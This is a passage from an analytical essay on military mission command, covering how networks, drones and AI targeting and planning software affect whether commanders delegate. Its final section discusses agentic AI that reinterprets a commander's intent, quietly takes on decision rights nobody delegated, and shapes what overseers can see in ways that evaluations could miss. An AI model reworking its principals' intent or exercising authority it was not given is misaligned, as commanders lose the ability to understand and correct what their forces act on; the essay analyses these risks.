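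A comparison with the Marines is more informative. The commander of the 1st Marine Division ran his part of the advance from one Humvee, with two aides, a satellite telephone and a map from which an aide rubbed out the enemy's symbols. Simonetti and Tripodi described the division as largely free to make its own decisions, and attributed this to its superiors' choice. The Marines may have been less tempted to intervene in the close fight, but the Army division in the same campaign had a better network and also left that fight to its subordinates.

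The network did lead most Army commanders to stop asking their staffs to compare several courses of action. They picked one themselves and told the staff to work out the details. This shifted decisions from the staff to the commander, but not to a higher level. It happened well before AI was available to draft the options.

### Approval for strikes

Command was more centralised in the campaigns that followed in Iraq and Afghanistan. Vandergriff mentions heavy oversight of small units and rules that required several layers of command to approve supporting fire. Simonetti and Tripodi noted that in Afghanistan the theatre commander sometimes made that decision.

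Such rules make headquarters take longer to decide, and the gunmen may have left before the last level of command approves a strike. A commander who keeps the rule anyway has decided that killing civilians by mistake would be worse than letting some gunmen escape, which may well be right in a war for the population's support. Nobody could apply the rule without good radio links, but it comes from that judgment rather than from an urge to interfere when a commander sees the fighting on a screen.

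A purely cultural explanation does not easily account for the contrast with the advance on Baghdad. The same personnel system had produced the officers of 2003, yet Vandergriff lists the 3rd Infantry Division's advance among his examples of the style he admires. Supporters of the cultural view can partly answer this by pointing out that the division had trained and rehearsed together before the war. Orsini distinguishes trust within a unit, which its members win or lose every day, from soldiers' trust in the Army as an institution. A well-prepared division can have trust within the unit even if its soldiers don't trust the Army.

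The contrast is also hard to explain by technology alone, because headquarters had a live map in both periods. The kind of war had changed. In the later campaigns there were often few fights at once, so a general had time to attend to them, and each could become a political scandal. Storr similarly argues that in peacekeeping a minister can interfere with a roadblock because there is only one.

### Equipment for the platoon and for headquarters

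"Technology" is also too broad a word, because a night sight and a surveillance aircraft affect a chain of command very differently. In their October 2026 study scoring the doctrines, technologies and operations of 1989 to 1993, Berntsen and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of effect. They concentrate on American units of battalion size and below and on four technologies: satellite navigation, secure radios, airborne radar that tracks vehicles, and night vision.

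They add up the scores in chronological order. If three events scored +1, +1 and -1, the running total would go 1, 2, 1. Plotted as a line, the total shows when the Army was moving toward mission command and when it was moving away.

The four technologies had different effects on mission command. Equipment that tactical units used themselves mostly supported it. Satellite navigation let a company cross a desert without landmarks, and night sights let it fight around the clock. Technology that linked levels of command tended to damage trust between them, because headquarters saw more than before and understood the situation differently from the people in it. The radios had both effects, since they kept units in contact but also led superiors to expect prompt answers.

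The running total depends heavily on which events the researchers chose and on their judgement in coding each one. It also weights all events equally, though their importance varies widely, so a new radio can change the total as much as a new field manual. The study is best read as a careful description of one period.

In the Gulf War, VII Corps tried to control a battle using a picture that was already wrong. After an American cavalry squadron broke the Iraqi rear guard at 73 Easting, the corps brought up its artillery to bombard what it took to be the main Iraqi defences. According to Vandergriff, the Iraqis were withdrawing, and the pause helped them get away.

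### Drone video and jamming

Small drones fall on both sides of this division. A platoon that flies its own drone can see over the next hedge, but the video can also go to a command post in the rear. In Ukraine, commanders have often followed small assault groups on drone video and guided them by radio. This is the closest real case to Bateman's battalion, and in some ways it goes further, because the commander is directing a handful of soldiers on foot.

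Senior commanders can have good reasons to steer a group directly. From above, a commander can see an enemy soldier behind a wall that the group is about to pass, and can warn the group within seconds. The group may also consist of newly trained soldiers without an experienced leader. But a commander can steer only one group at a time, so direct control is likely to be common when a battalion has one or two small assaults under way and rarer in a general offensive with twenty.

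Drone video also removes an old complaint among front-line soldiers. In C4ISRNET's *Will new Army network tech lead to more or less micromanagement* (2019), soldiers testing new equipment said that commanders saw them only as dots on a map and didn't always know what was happening to them. With video, commanders can see the soldiers themselves, so they are more tempted to give orders, and those orders are more likely to be right.

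The unequal view that Bateman described persists after a generation of new equipment. Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* contrasts a brigade staff watching drone feeds on large displays in a protected operations centre with a company commander using a single tablet in a cramped basement under artillery fire. The company commander's few helpers are busy with supplies, casualties and the radio.

The opposite has also happened in Ukraine, where Russian jamming has cut off small units and left their leaders to decide alone. American brigades now train for this. The Modern War Institute's *Decentralizing the Fight* describes a typical night at a training centre in Louisiana, where the opposing force sends quadcopters to look for the visiting brigade's main command post. When it finds the post, it attacks with long-range fire, simulated chemical weapons and a cyber attack.

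Jamming forces a headquarters to delegate, even to captains who are out of practice at making decisions. An army can therefore experience both of Bateman's outcomes in the same week, with close control while the video works and hesitation when it stops.

### Doctrine after the forecast

American manuals showed no sign that mission command was dying. In December 1997, nine months after the digital brigade's exercise, Ryan's *Initiative and Intent* described Army doctrine as swinging toward decentralised operations. The Army adopted the term "mission command" in 2003. In late 2009 General Martin Dempsey, then head of Army training and doctrine, ordered that the term replace "command and control" as the name of a whole branch of the Army's work. In 2012 he issued a white paper on mission command, and the Army formally introduced it as a philosophy. A simplified manual followed in 2019.

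In *Mission Command and Multi-Domain Battle Don't Mix* (2017), Conrad Crane, a historian who teaches at the Army War College, is sceptical about what all this achieved. He found that his students usually defined mission command in a way that let them do as they liked while their subordinates did exactly what they were supposed to. By 2017 the Army used the term for a concept, a doctrine and a function, each defined differently.

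Senior officers admitted that practice lagged behind. General Stephen Townsend, who held Dempsey's old post in 2019, reported that leaders in the field could explain mission command well. "They didn't believe it," he told Army Times in *How changes to mission command will mean soldiers taking risks* (2019), meaning they doubted they could really use it. Townsend wanted commanders to issue an order with just enough direction and let subordinates get on with it, and he expected the training centres to enforce the change.

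The difficulty also appears in Sweden, which has a much smaller army than the United States and its own personnel system. Nilsson (2021), in *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context*, surveyed Swedish Army officers and concluded that practising mission command today is "far from straightforward".

The growing prominence of mission command in the manuals is therefore weak evidence against the forecast. The emphasis may even be partly a response to the danger Bateman described. Officials told C4ISRNET in 2019 that the Army couldn't issue its new network without also changing doctrine, since overloaded commanders would otherwise try to micromanage the units below them. The Army would have less need to keep stressing mission command if its captains were already deciding for themselves. But the manuals do show that the people in charge of American doctrine never accepted Bateman's conclusion,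 and they give officers an official text to quote when a superior tries to micromanage them.

Crane thinks the manuals went too far. He argues that armies praise or condemn initiative according to its results. The German general Guderian is famous for stretching his orders in France in 1940, while the Japanese general Mutaguchi is notorious for his drive into India in 1944, which ended in disaster. Crane expects future battles against a strong enemy to depend on short openings in the air, at sea and in computer networks, which a joint commander must create and use in a careful sequence. A captain who acts alone could spoil that sequence. On this view, a commander may have good reason to tighten control, and may not be doing so because of a bad culture or the temptation to watch the front on a screen.

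### What seeing the front explains

Armies practised detailed command long before they had networks. The French prepared "methodical battle" for 1940 with written plans and fixed timetables, which didn't require generals to have a live view of the front. Habit, training and fear of mistakes explain that kind of control well. They still explain much of the American record, including the centralised training schedules and the captains who didn't believe Townsend's predecessors.

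Directing a platoon from miles away during a fight is a different practice, and technology explains more of it. A general can't do it without seeing or hearing something of the platoon and being able to communicate with it. In Vietnam this meant circling overhead in a helicopter, which limited how many fights one officer could join. Video and satellite radio remove most of that limit. Without them, no reform of the personnel system would have made this remote control possible.

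Yet being able to see the front does not by itself predict whether senior commanders will take over, as the contrast between the advance on Baghdad and the later campaigns suggests. It also matters how many fights are going on at once and how serious a mistake would be. The German army had no new means of watching the front in 1941, but Crane describes how Hitler and his chief of staff, Franz Halder, withdrew much of their generals' freedom after the failure before Moscow, despite the army's famous culture of initiative.

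So senior commanders take over mainly when they can see the front, have time to look and fear the consequences of an error. Culture matters most after the crisis, when the commander has to hand the decision back. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for the British government, concludes that institutional change matters as much as technology in how well new command systems work. The same seems roughly true of delegation, although the study examined effectiveness and the risk of escalation.

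How much weight each of the two deserves is still a matter of judgement, because the studies since 1996 measured speed, casualties and officers' opinions. The training centres could gather better evidence with equipment like that of 1997. They would give half the visiting brigades a live video feed at headquarters and withhold it from the rest, then use the radio recordings to count the orders that skipped a level of command. By RAND's estimate, each group would need at least twelve exercises. The National Training Center hosted about one brigade a month in the 1990s, so at that pace the test would take two years.

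## Whether AI speeds up command as much as it speeds up action

No army appears to have run that experiment, but several have spent the past two years timing AI software that finds targets, drafts plans and passes orders. The two forecasts about the end of mission command depend on opposite results from these timings. Bateman's is right only if headquarters can catch up with events, while the machine-speed forecast is right only if events move too fast even for the platoon leader.

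To support Bateman, a trial would have to measure the time between a platoon's report and the order it gets back, compare that with how long the target stayed in place, and count how many such exchanges one headquarters can handle in an hour. A trial supporting the machine-speed forecast would have to show that a trained person on the spot, with authority to act, still decides too late, as an Aegis crew does against a salvo of fast missiles.

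Most published figures give only the total time from spotting a target to hitting it. If that took three minutes, a general may have approved the shot, or a sergeant may have fired without asking anyone. The total can't support either forecast until it is split into steps: detecting the target, proposing a response, approving it, sending the order to a unit, and moving the unit or its shell or drone.

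### The Air Force's planning experiments

The most careful timings are for proposing actions. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, in which software companies built tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first, held in April. Battle managers worked through a simulated combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Their average decision time fell to about a seventh, and the software made errors about as often as people did. The Air Force produced these results itself. The crews also always did the unaided round first, so practice may account for part of the gain.

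In a July test, software and human crews each matched weapons to a target. The software took roughly eight seconds and the crews 16 minutes, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software offered ten options to the crews' three, but some of its options would not have worked. Claude gives the example of an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud.

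The Pentagon's official account of the July experiment is more favorable. It says the software was about as accurate as people and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need almost 17 hours, so the software would also have to choose which few to show.

The September experiment is the one in *The Machine Staff*, in which the best software planned roughly 20 times as fast as people and produced far fewer unworkable plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave most of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under stress. Most participants knew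 only air operations, and one was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They all had about 20 pages to read beforehand and forgot parts of them under pressure. The human planners' score is therefore probably a poor guide to how an experienced staff would do on a familiar job.

The software also had some help. Henley (2026) explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff entered events such as airfield closures by hand. Conditions such as cloud had caused problems for the software in July.

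None of these figures separately measures the time a commander takes to approve a plan. Ohlund's programme divides making an executable plan into 13 steps, one of which is proposing options. If all 13 took equally long, cutting that step's time to zero would save about 8 percent of the total. The steps surely differ in length, and proposing options may well be one of the longer ones, but making it 20 times faster would not make the whole headquarters 20 times faster.

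A follow-up in May 2026 combined three of the steps, and the time saving was smaller. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia says one tasking used to take a team 50 minutes to an hour, and with the software the team finished five or six in that time. Each still took about ten minutes, presumably because people had to read and check the software's output. This is one participant's estimate, made while the Air Force was still analysing its data.

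Ohlund's account of the software's purpose bears on Bateman's forecast. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a battle manager has no authority to use a space or cyber weapon but can "package the options for the general". The software speeds up that packaging, which helps whoever holds the authority, and in this design that is usually somebody senior.

### Orders from a division to a gun platoon

The Army's successor to Force XXI is Next Generation Command and Control, a collection of radios, small computers, shared data and apps. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado and the 25th in Hawaii began testing prototypes in 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that during the Ivy Sting 3 exercise that December, the 4th Division's headquarters sent firing orders straight to a platoon of towed guns. Bateman had imagined a battalion commander directing a platoon this way, but here the orders came from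 a division, a much larger unit.

Before a gun fires, somebody must check that no aircraft is in the way, no friendly soldiers are near the target and the gun is ready. These checks could take as long as 20 minutes, according to The Washington Times. Major Walt Ange, who runs the division's cell that does them, said they now take seconds. Some missions failed because the software could not yet calculate them.

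This is weaker evidence of centralisation than it first seems. Gunners have always fired at targets that somebody else picked, so an order to hit a map reference takes little freedom from them. A division telling an infantry platoon which hedge to use would be a clearer case. In the Ivy Sting exercises, a commander also still decided whether to fire at the targets that software nominated from sensor data (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*).

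Much of the time saved came from no longer having to retype data between computers that could not exchange it. In the fifth Ivy Sting, according to the software's maker (ASDNews, 2026), a special operations unit found a target, a commander picked one of the software's options, and a Marine rocket unit received the order without anyone retyping it. The maker says this cut the time from hours to minutes. *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* (Bailey, 2026) describes the same change in Hawaii, where observers' reports now reach the guns digitally.

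The most dramatic figure comes from an older American trial in which soldiers and Marines practised passing the location of an inflatable tank from one service's system to the other's. In Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, an officer of the Army corps that ran the trial says that this first took 743 minutes, and a few years later less than one. Human thinking could not have filled most of those twelve hours, so most of the saving must have come from fixing the connection. Breaking Defense (2025) reported another claim of "hours to minutes" from the director of the US agency that runs part of the Maven targeting software, but it concerns one unit's targeting cell in one exercise.

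The largest test of the Army's new network involved about 9,000 people in the California desert in July 2026. In AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says* (2026), the 4th Division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, says that processing took under four minutes per target. He also reports 60 percent more artillery fire, which he partly credits to the division's management of the flow. Ellis spent ten months building the prototype, so he is hardly a neutral judge. The official announcement, the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), says only that the system shortens the time from target to strike.

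Other claims are best ignored until somebody publishes a measurement. Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control* (2026) promises "minutes to seconds" for its version of the system. Osborn (2026), on a defence news site, claims that sensor-to-shooter times fall to milliseconds, but a shell fired at a target 15 kilometres away takes well over half a minute to land.

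Planning a whole operation takes longer than processing targets. Onebrief's *Compressing Army Planning Timelines from Hours to Minutes* quotes one user of the firm's planning software, who says a three-hour job now takes 30 to 40 minutes. If that is typical, a division still needs half an hour to plan something that a company commander in contact with the enemy may have to decide in two minutes.

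### Detection to strike in Ukraine

The Ukrainian figures come from a real war, but often from people who are proud of the software and want to promote it. Delta, Ukraine's shared digital battle map, collects drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images. In *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a battalion chief of staff says the time between a unit's report and the first artillery rounds has fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

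They also describe one such attack from a regiment's bunker. Software marked a running Russian soldier on a drone's video, and a duty officer logged the position, which appeared on the map of every unit nearby. Within minutes three drones were in the air. When the first missed, the duty officer passed its video and the location to drone teams from two other units. In their account, nobody asks a higher headquarters for permission. Neighbouring units coordinated directly, much as Cebrowski hoped, while the American division saved time by sending orders down the chain of command.

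In *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes*, Epstein (2025) reports that Delta often cuts the time from spotting a target to striking it to two minutes. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers a little over three kilometres in that time. The fastest strikes therefore need a weapon close by, so they depend on how many drones an army owns as well as how quickly its officers decide.

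The biggest time saving may owe little to AI. In Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers "Uber" for strikes* (2026), a Ukrainian corps explains that units used to write a target report, send it up the chain of command and wait for a decision, sometimes for three days. Now the Delta map shows which unit can hit the target, and a dispatcher assigns that unit, as with a taxi. The corps could have dropped the written report years earlier by telling its battalions to shoot without asking, but the map lets it do so without several units wasting ammunition on the same target. The strike would be equally fast whether the dispatcher worked at corps or battalion level.

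Armies managed strikes within minutes before any of this software existed. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the British think tank RUSI, reports that Russian units in the Donbas routinely hit Ukrainian forces within minutes in 2014 and 2015. Yet *Adaptation Under Fire*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that Russian fire missions in 2022 were frequently delayed by up to four hours. It attributes the delays to too few drones, broken communications and unclear areas of responsibility, among other things. The 2014 force was small, and the larger 2022 force was badly organised.

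*Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025) reports, citing the Ukrainian defence ministry, that Delta's software recognises 70 percent of Russian equipment, in 2.2 seconds on average. That time excludes the hours a drone may spend searching before anything comes into view.

| Step | Earlier time | Time with new software | Who gave the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
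| Detect | No comparable figure | 2.2 seconds on average, for 70 percent of equipment | Ukraine's defence ministry, in Ukrainska Pravda |
| Propose | 16 minutes | About 8 seconds | A US general, on a simulation, in The War Zone |
| Approve (safety checks only) | Up to 20 minutes | Seconds | An officer of the division testing the system, in The Washington Times |
| Transmit | 743 minutes | Under 1 minute | An officer of the corps that ran the trial, in Army Times |
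| Move | Depends on distance | No saving reported | |

The rows come from different trials, so they can't be added into one before-and-after total. They show that the time saved is in handling information, but none of the trials includes the time a commander takes to think about a strike.

For ground combat, these figures fit Bateman's forecast better than the machine-speed one. Headquarters that used to need 20 minutes or more can now act within about four when the network works, which is quick enough to catch many targets. Four minutes is ample time for a captain who needs 30 seconds to decide, so the figures don't suggest that strikes on guns or trucks have become too fast for human decisions.

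### What one commander can handle in an hour

To control its units centrally, a headquarters must keep up with all their decisions as well as act quickly on a single target. A made-up example shows how much difference AI could make. Suppose a headquarters controls twelve units, and each raises three decisions an hour. If the commander spends two minutes on each of the 36 decisions, every hour brings 72 minutes of work. The backlog grows by 12 minutes an hour, and after five hours a captain who calls will wait an hour for an answer. Even a commander who wanted to make every decision would have to delegate at least six an hour to keep up.

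Now suppose software sorts the reports and proposes an action, so that each decision takes 20 seconds. The same 36 decisions take 12 minutes, and the commander has 48 minutes to spare. AI can make central control feasible where limited attention used to prevent it. Storr's government minister, who could interfere with only one section commander at a time, could now get through all of them in a morning.

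A sixfold saving is consistent with what Air Force crews reported, though they were preparing options, not approving them. Staffs may gain even more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Such savings help to explain the pace of American strikes on Iran in 2026, but they don't show whether anybody can weigh a strike properly in 20 seconds.

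The same software also creates work because it finds more targets. Ellis reported a 60 percent rise in artillery fire. If decisions rose by the same proportion, the commander's load would go from 12 minutes an hour to about 19, which is still comfortable. If each unit needed 15 decisions an hour instead of three, making them would again take the commander the full hour.

Decisions also tend to arrive together, since an attack causes trouble everywhere at once. If all twelve units call at the same moment, the last gets its answer after four minutes, compared with 24 before. But if the opportunity to act lasts only three minutes, three of the twelve get their answers too late. Twelve captains who each need a full minute to decide would all finish within that minute, because they work at the same time. Central control with AI therefore looks worse in the minutes that decide a battle than it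 does on a steady day.

For the next few years AI will probably help headquarters more than it helps captains. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects, told Heininger that computing power is almost unlimited at the strategic level but that the foxhole is "an entirely different story". Joe Welch, the official who buys the Army's command systems, said in DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) that giving data and apps to higher headquarters is more straightforward than getting the right radios and small computers to the front. The gap Bateman complained about in 1996 could well widen before it closes.

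### Jamming

Nearly all the short times above assume working communications links. In May 2026 the Army attacked its own network during an exercise called Ivy Mass, using a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 teams of hackers. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) describes the exercise from the attackers' side. The attackers were most effective when they jammed the 4th Division only partly. Soldiers who lost their signal completely would have known they were being jammed and used their detection gear, but soldiers with a bad connection assumed their equipment was faulty and spent time trying to fix it. Varying the jamming at random also put the division's units out of sync with one another.

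Partial jamming also complicates mission command. The German rule for abandoning a mission requires that the superior be out of reach, which a subordinate can easily judge when the radio is dead. If the radio partly works, a captain can keep believing that the answer will come in another minute, and one who is used to getting answers within four minutes has good reason to wait. The Army expects the new network's software to get better at recognising jamming.

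Losing the network doesn't by itself lead subordinates to make good decisions. According to Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* (2026), units that fall back on voice radio in Army wargames lose the shared map and decide more slowly. Their subordinates then move without coordinating, and the opposing force picks them off one at a time. Leonhard feared that initiative would lead to this, but here it happens to units that have come to depend on the map.

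The July test in the desert probably overstates the network's performance. In *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026), the officer in charge of simulation says that the Army is still working on models of badly degraded networks and hopes to have better ones for the next experiment. Even without those better models, DefenseScoop reported that soldiers complained of dropped connections and overheated hardware, and that some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

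### Slow movement and a faster enemy

Software hasn't made soldiers or supplies move faster. In Ukraine it has helped slow them, because anything that moves near the front attracts a drone. Méheut and Konovalova credit Delta with helping to nearly halt Russian advances. *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, describes Russian attacks that relied for long periods on infantry moving on foot and gained little ground despite enormous losses. The front near Pokrovsk has barely moved since the winter of 2025, even though the town fell.

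Both sides' strikes take minutes, but their offensives take months, so the time pressure is on strikes and on the small moves made to avoid them.

Supply planning also depends on information that isn't in any network. In one of the 4th Division's vehicles, The Washington Times found the unit's supply status written on a piece of ration-pack cardboard behind the radio. The first sergeant knows more about the unit's fuel than the general does, and the division's software can't plan around that information, until somebody types it in.

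The enemy speeds up as well. The Ukrainian battalion's three to five minutes help only against a Russian gun that stays put for longer than that. According to CEPA, Russia shortened its own delay by using drones that both find a target and crash into it, so an observer no longer has to send a message to a gun. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans add that Russian units now hunt Ukrainian drone operators, although Russia still struggles to turn its better strikes into breakthroughs. Western armies are behind both sides. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone units using Delta devastated NATO formations in simulated attacks.

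An army under this kind of threat spreads out. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans recount that Soviet theorists of the 1980s expected precise weapons to break up the front, leaving battalions and regiments to do most of the fighting with divisions in support. At Ivy Mass, the commander of the opposing force told his units to be "uncomfortably dispersed". Ellis thinks the new network makes such dispersal possible because he can command from anywhere. But each group that splits off also brings decisions to the commander. If the twelve units in the illustration each split into four, and every part still raises three decisions an hour, the commander's work grows from 12 minutes to 48.

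## Whether a machine can be given a commander's intent

A headquarters directing 48 scattered groups could leave some decisions to software, and some of the groups may be drones or driverless vehicles. An Aegis crew already lets software fire, but only under rules the crew wrote for cases it foresaw. If commanders hand over more decisions than that, mission command can survive only if a machine can be given an aim and the reason for it, and then choose well when the plan fails.

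### How well officers read intent

Intent passes between people less reliably than the manuals imply. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) reports research on the question, and Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Shattuck described the experiment for fellow officers in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*. Four US battalion commanders each received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. They had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs and brief them back. The commanders thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

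The researchers then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their assigned task but could still achieve the battalion commander's overall goal. In the other, they had finished their task easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what the company commanders ought to do, then compared this with what the company commanders chose.

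The company commanders' choices matched the battalion commander's intent in 17 of 32 cases, or 53 percent. Three of the 17 matched only by accident, because the company commander had misread the report. In three more, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it as "thinking along the right lines". Excluding those six leaves 11 of 32, or 34 percent.

Most of the officers who failed didn't refer to the intent statement. Some stuck to their assigned task after a nearby event had endangered the battalion's larger aim, and a few put off acting until they knew more. Some disagreed with their superiors about what doctrinal terms meant. Time in the job, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference, though a sample of sixteen officers is too small to rule out a modest one.

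The experiment measured agreement with a superior, so a company commander who missed the intent may still have had a good idea. It was also a paper exercise. Still, the results set a fairly low standard for software.

### Principles written for people

In a 2020 paper for the Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA), the security scholar Robert Bunker asked which of the US Army's principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. He pointed out that the doctrine was written with only people in mind. Machines have no morals or emotions, he wrote, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) compared the principles listed by NATO and five national forces, and revised Bunker's answers.

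| Principle | Can it apply to a machine? Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Intent and mission orders | Partly | Yes, both |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, if a working model of the mission counts |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, inside limits the commander sets |

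The revised verdicts rest largely on a fictional story about a robot ambulance. Although they look like a report of progress, they are judgments about what a good enough machine could do.

Competence seems the easiest principle to carry over to machines, because testers can measure it. But an army assumes that an officer who can plan a river crossing can also read a map, and it can't assume that software able to do a hard task can also do an easier one. Major Cody Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, gives an example from the evaluator METR. Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols concludes that armies should qualify software task by task, as they do soldiers.

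A machine's inability to trust its commander may matter less than it seems. Captains need that trust because acting without asking first can put their careers at risk, and software has no career to protect. The commander's trust in the machine is the harder problem. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College's press, points out that the usual grounds for trusting AI, such as good data and past accuracy, help least when its output is a plan. Whether a plan worked doesn't reliably show whether its reasoning was sound or whether a better plan was available.

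On shared understanding, Hepworth and colleagues weaken their own "yes" by conceding that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has defined what it would mean for a machine to understand a mission. Jensen and Kwon's inventory of reference cases and Lacey's order of tens of thousands of pages are both meant to supply the missing background, but neither comes with a way to check whether it worked.

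The "yes" for risk acceptance depends on what "risk acceptance" means. Software can estimate the chance that the enemy will spot a vehicle on a given road, but in an army, accepting a risk also means deciding that the possible loss is worth it and answering for the result. In the ambulance story, the human commander does both.

### From map boxes to written orders

Until recently, an order to a machine was a list of settings. An operator drew an area on a map, set a time limit and chose which kinds of target counted, and the software applied those rules. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) explains that such a system could raise an alarm when something crossed a line only if somebody had thought of that line beforehand, and that a commander couldn't tell it halfway through an operation to start looking for a hostage.

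Language models remove this obstacle. In Davidovic's example, a commander writes that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks the software to work out which one. The software compares the camera feeds, finds a patch of blue that fits the hostage's clothing in three of the feeds, and offers a probable answer. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language by stating "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Such an instruction is close to a mission order, but the list leaves out the reason for the mission, which is half of a commander's intent.

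An agent built on a language model splits a goal into smaller ones, uses other software and sensors to pursue them, checks the results and tries again. If told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it might set separate goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors, then reorder them when a new aircraft appeared on radar. Davidovic objects that in doing so the model is reworking the commander's intent.

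A captain also interprets intent, and mission command depends on it, so interpretation can't be the whole problem. Her stronger argument is that software would be doing the interpreting. Most proposals for governing AI in weapons require human judgement somewhere in the process. If software decides which reports to believe and which sensors to task, it largely determines which truck a missile hits, and no person's judgement explains the choice. She concludes that armies can't justify using such agents to combine data or manage battles where lives are at stake. On this argument, even an agent that interpreted intent better than Shattuck's company commanders would be unacceptable.

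### A casualty and a fallen tree

The Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* illustrates intent with a simple order to take a hill in order to provide cover for the unit below. A subordinate who knows the reason can stop climbing if that unit has left.

The ambulance story tests this more fully. An infantry commander has an unconscious soldier who needs surgery, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander loads the soldier onto a driverless vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks the partly hidden one and gives a spoken order to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must report and recommend what to do.

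A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent to the trip. The vehicle's message to the commander fails in a radio dead zone, so the vehicle takes the detour at once. The commander approves when the message finally arrives. If the whole trip takes 40 minutes, the order allowed 2 minutes of delay and the detour adds 2 minutes 48 seconds. Waiting for an answer could easily have taken longer. The detour would even pass the stricter German test for abandoning a mission, since the matter was urgent, the commander was out of reach and the later approval showed that the commander agreed.

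But this case is easy, because saving the life, staying hidden and avoiding delay all favour the detour over waiting beside a tree. It would be harder if the soldier's blood pressure collapsed ten minutes into the trip, with the radio still dead. The order puts concealment before speed, but the hidden track would take 30 more minutes and the open road 15.

The commander put staying hidden first because a vehicle crossing open ground could draw fire onto the platoon it had just left. Several kilometres away the platoon is no longer at risk, so a good subordinate would probably take the road and accept the danger to the vehicle and its passenger. Software with only the ranking would stay under the trees while the soldier died. Software that put the soldier's life above everything would have taken the open road from the start and exposed the platoon. The Modern War Institute article advises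 commanders to rank their priorities in a strict order, but here either order gives the wrong route at one end of the journey. The right choice depends on why the commander wanted the vehicle hidden, and the spoken order didn't include that reason.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, notes that most evaluations assume the criteria for success are fully specified, while real tasks often depend on unstated constraints. A vehicle could pass every test of routes, delays and detection and still fail when the reason behind a rule no longer applies.

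### Telling initiative from error

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (August 2026) examined whether existing test methods can cope with agentic AI. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents and interviewed about a dozen experts. From these they identified eight assumptions that testers make about a system, for example that it behaves much the same way each time and that its goal stays fixed. They argue that agents weaken all eight. They base this on the properties of agents and the test methods, not on experiments, and classified programmes may have solutions they couldn't see.

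Their most awkward example for mission command is a system that coordinates several levels of headquarters and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. It may do so because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misinterpreted what the commander wants. The change and the orders that follow at lower levels look the same in either case, so the commander can't tell which assumptions the force is now acting on. Colonels face this problem with captains too, but a colonel can ask the captain and has some idea of what the captain is like.

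Testers usually sort similar cases into groups and try one from each. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that proposes moving a maintenance unit to a different support area and, an hour before the main attack, moving the unit that screens it. Both are reassignments, so a tester might put them in one group and check only the harmless one.

They also find delegation that no commander ordered. Suppose an agent keeps the shared map for a group of warships and chooses which ships' and aircraft's sensors to query to fill the gaps. Its choice of sources determines what the commander can reason about, so it holds some decision rights, meaning it has a share in making decisions. An intelligence officer has the same power, but somebody appointed that officer to use it. The agent also judges where the gaps are, so a map that looks complete partly reflects the agent's own opinion of what is missing.

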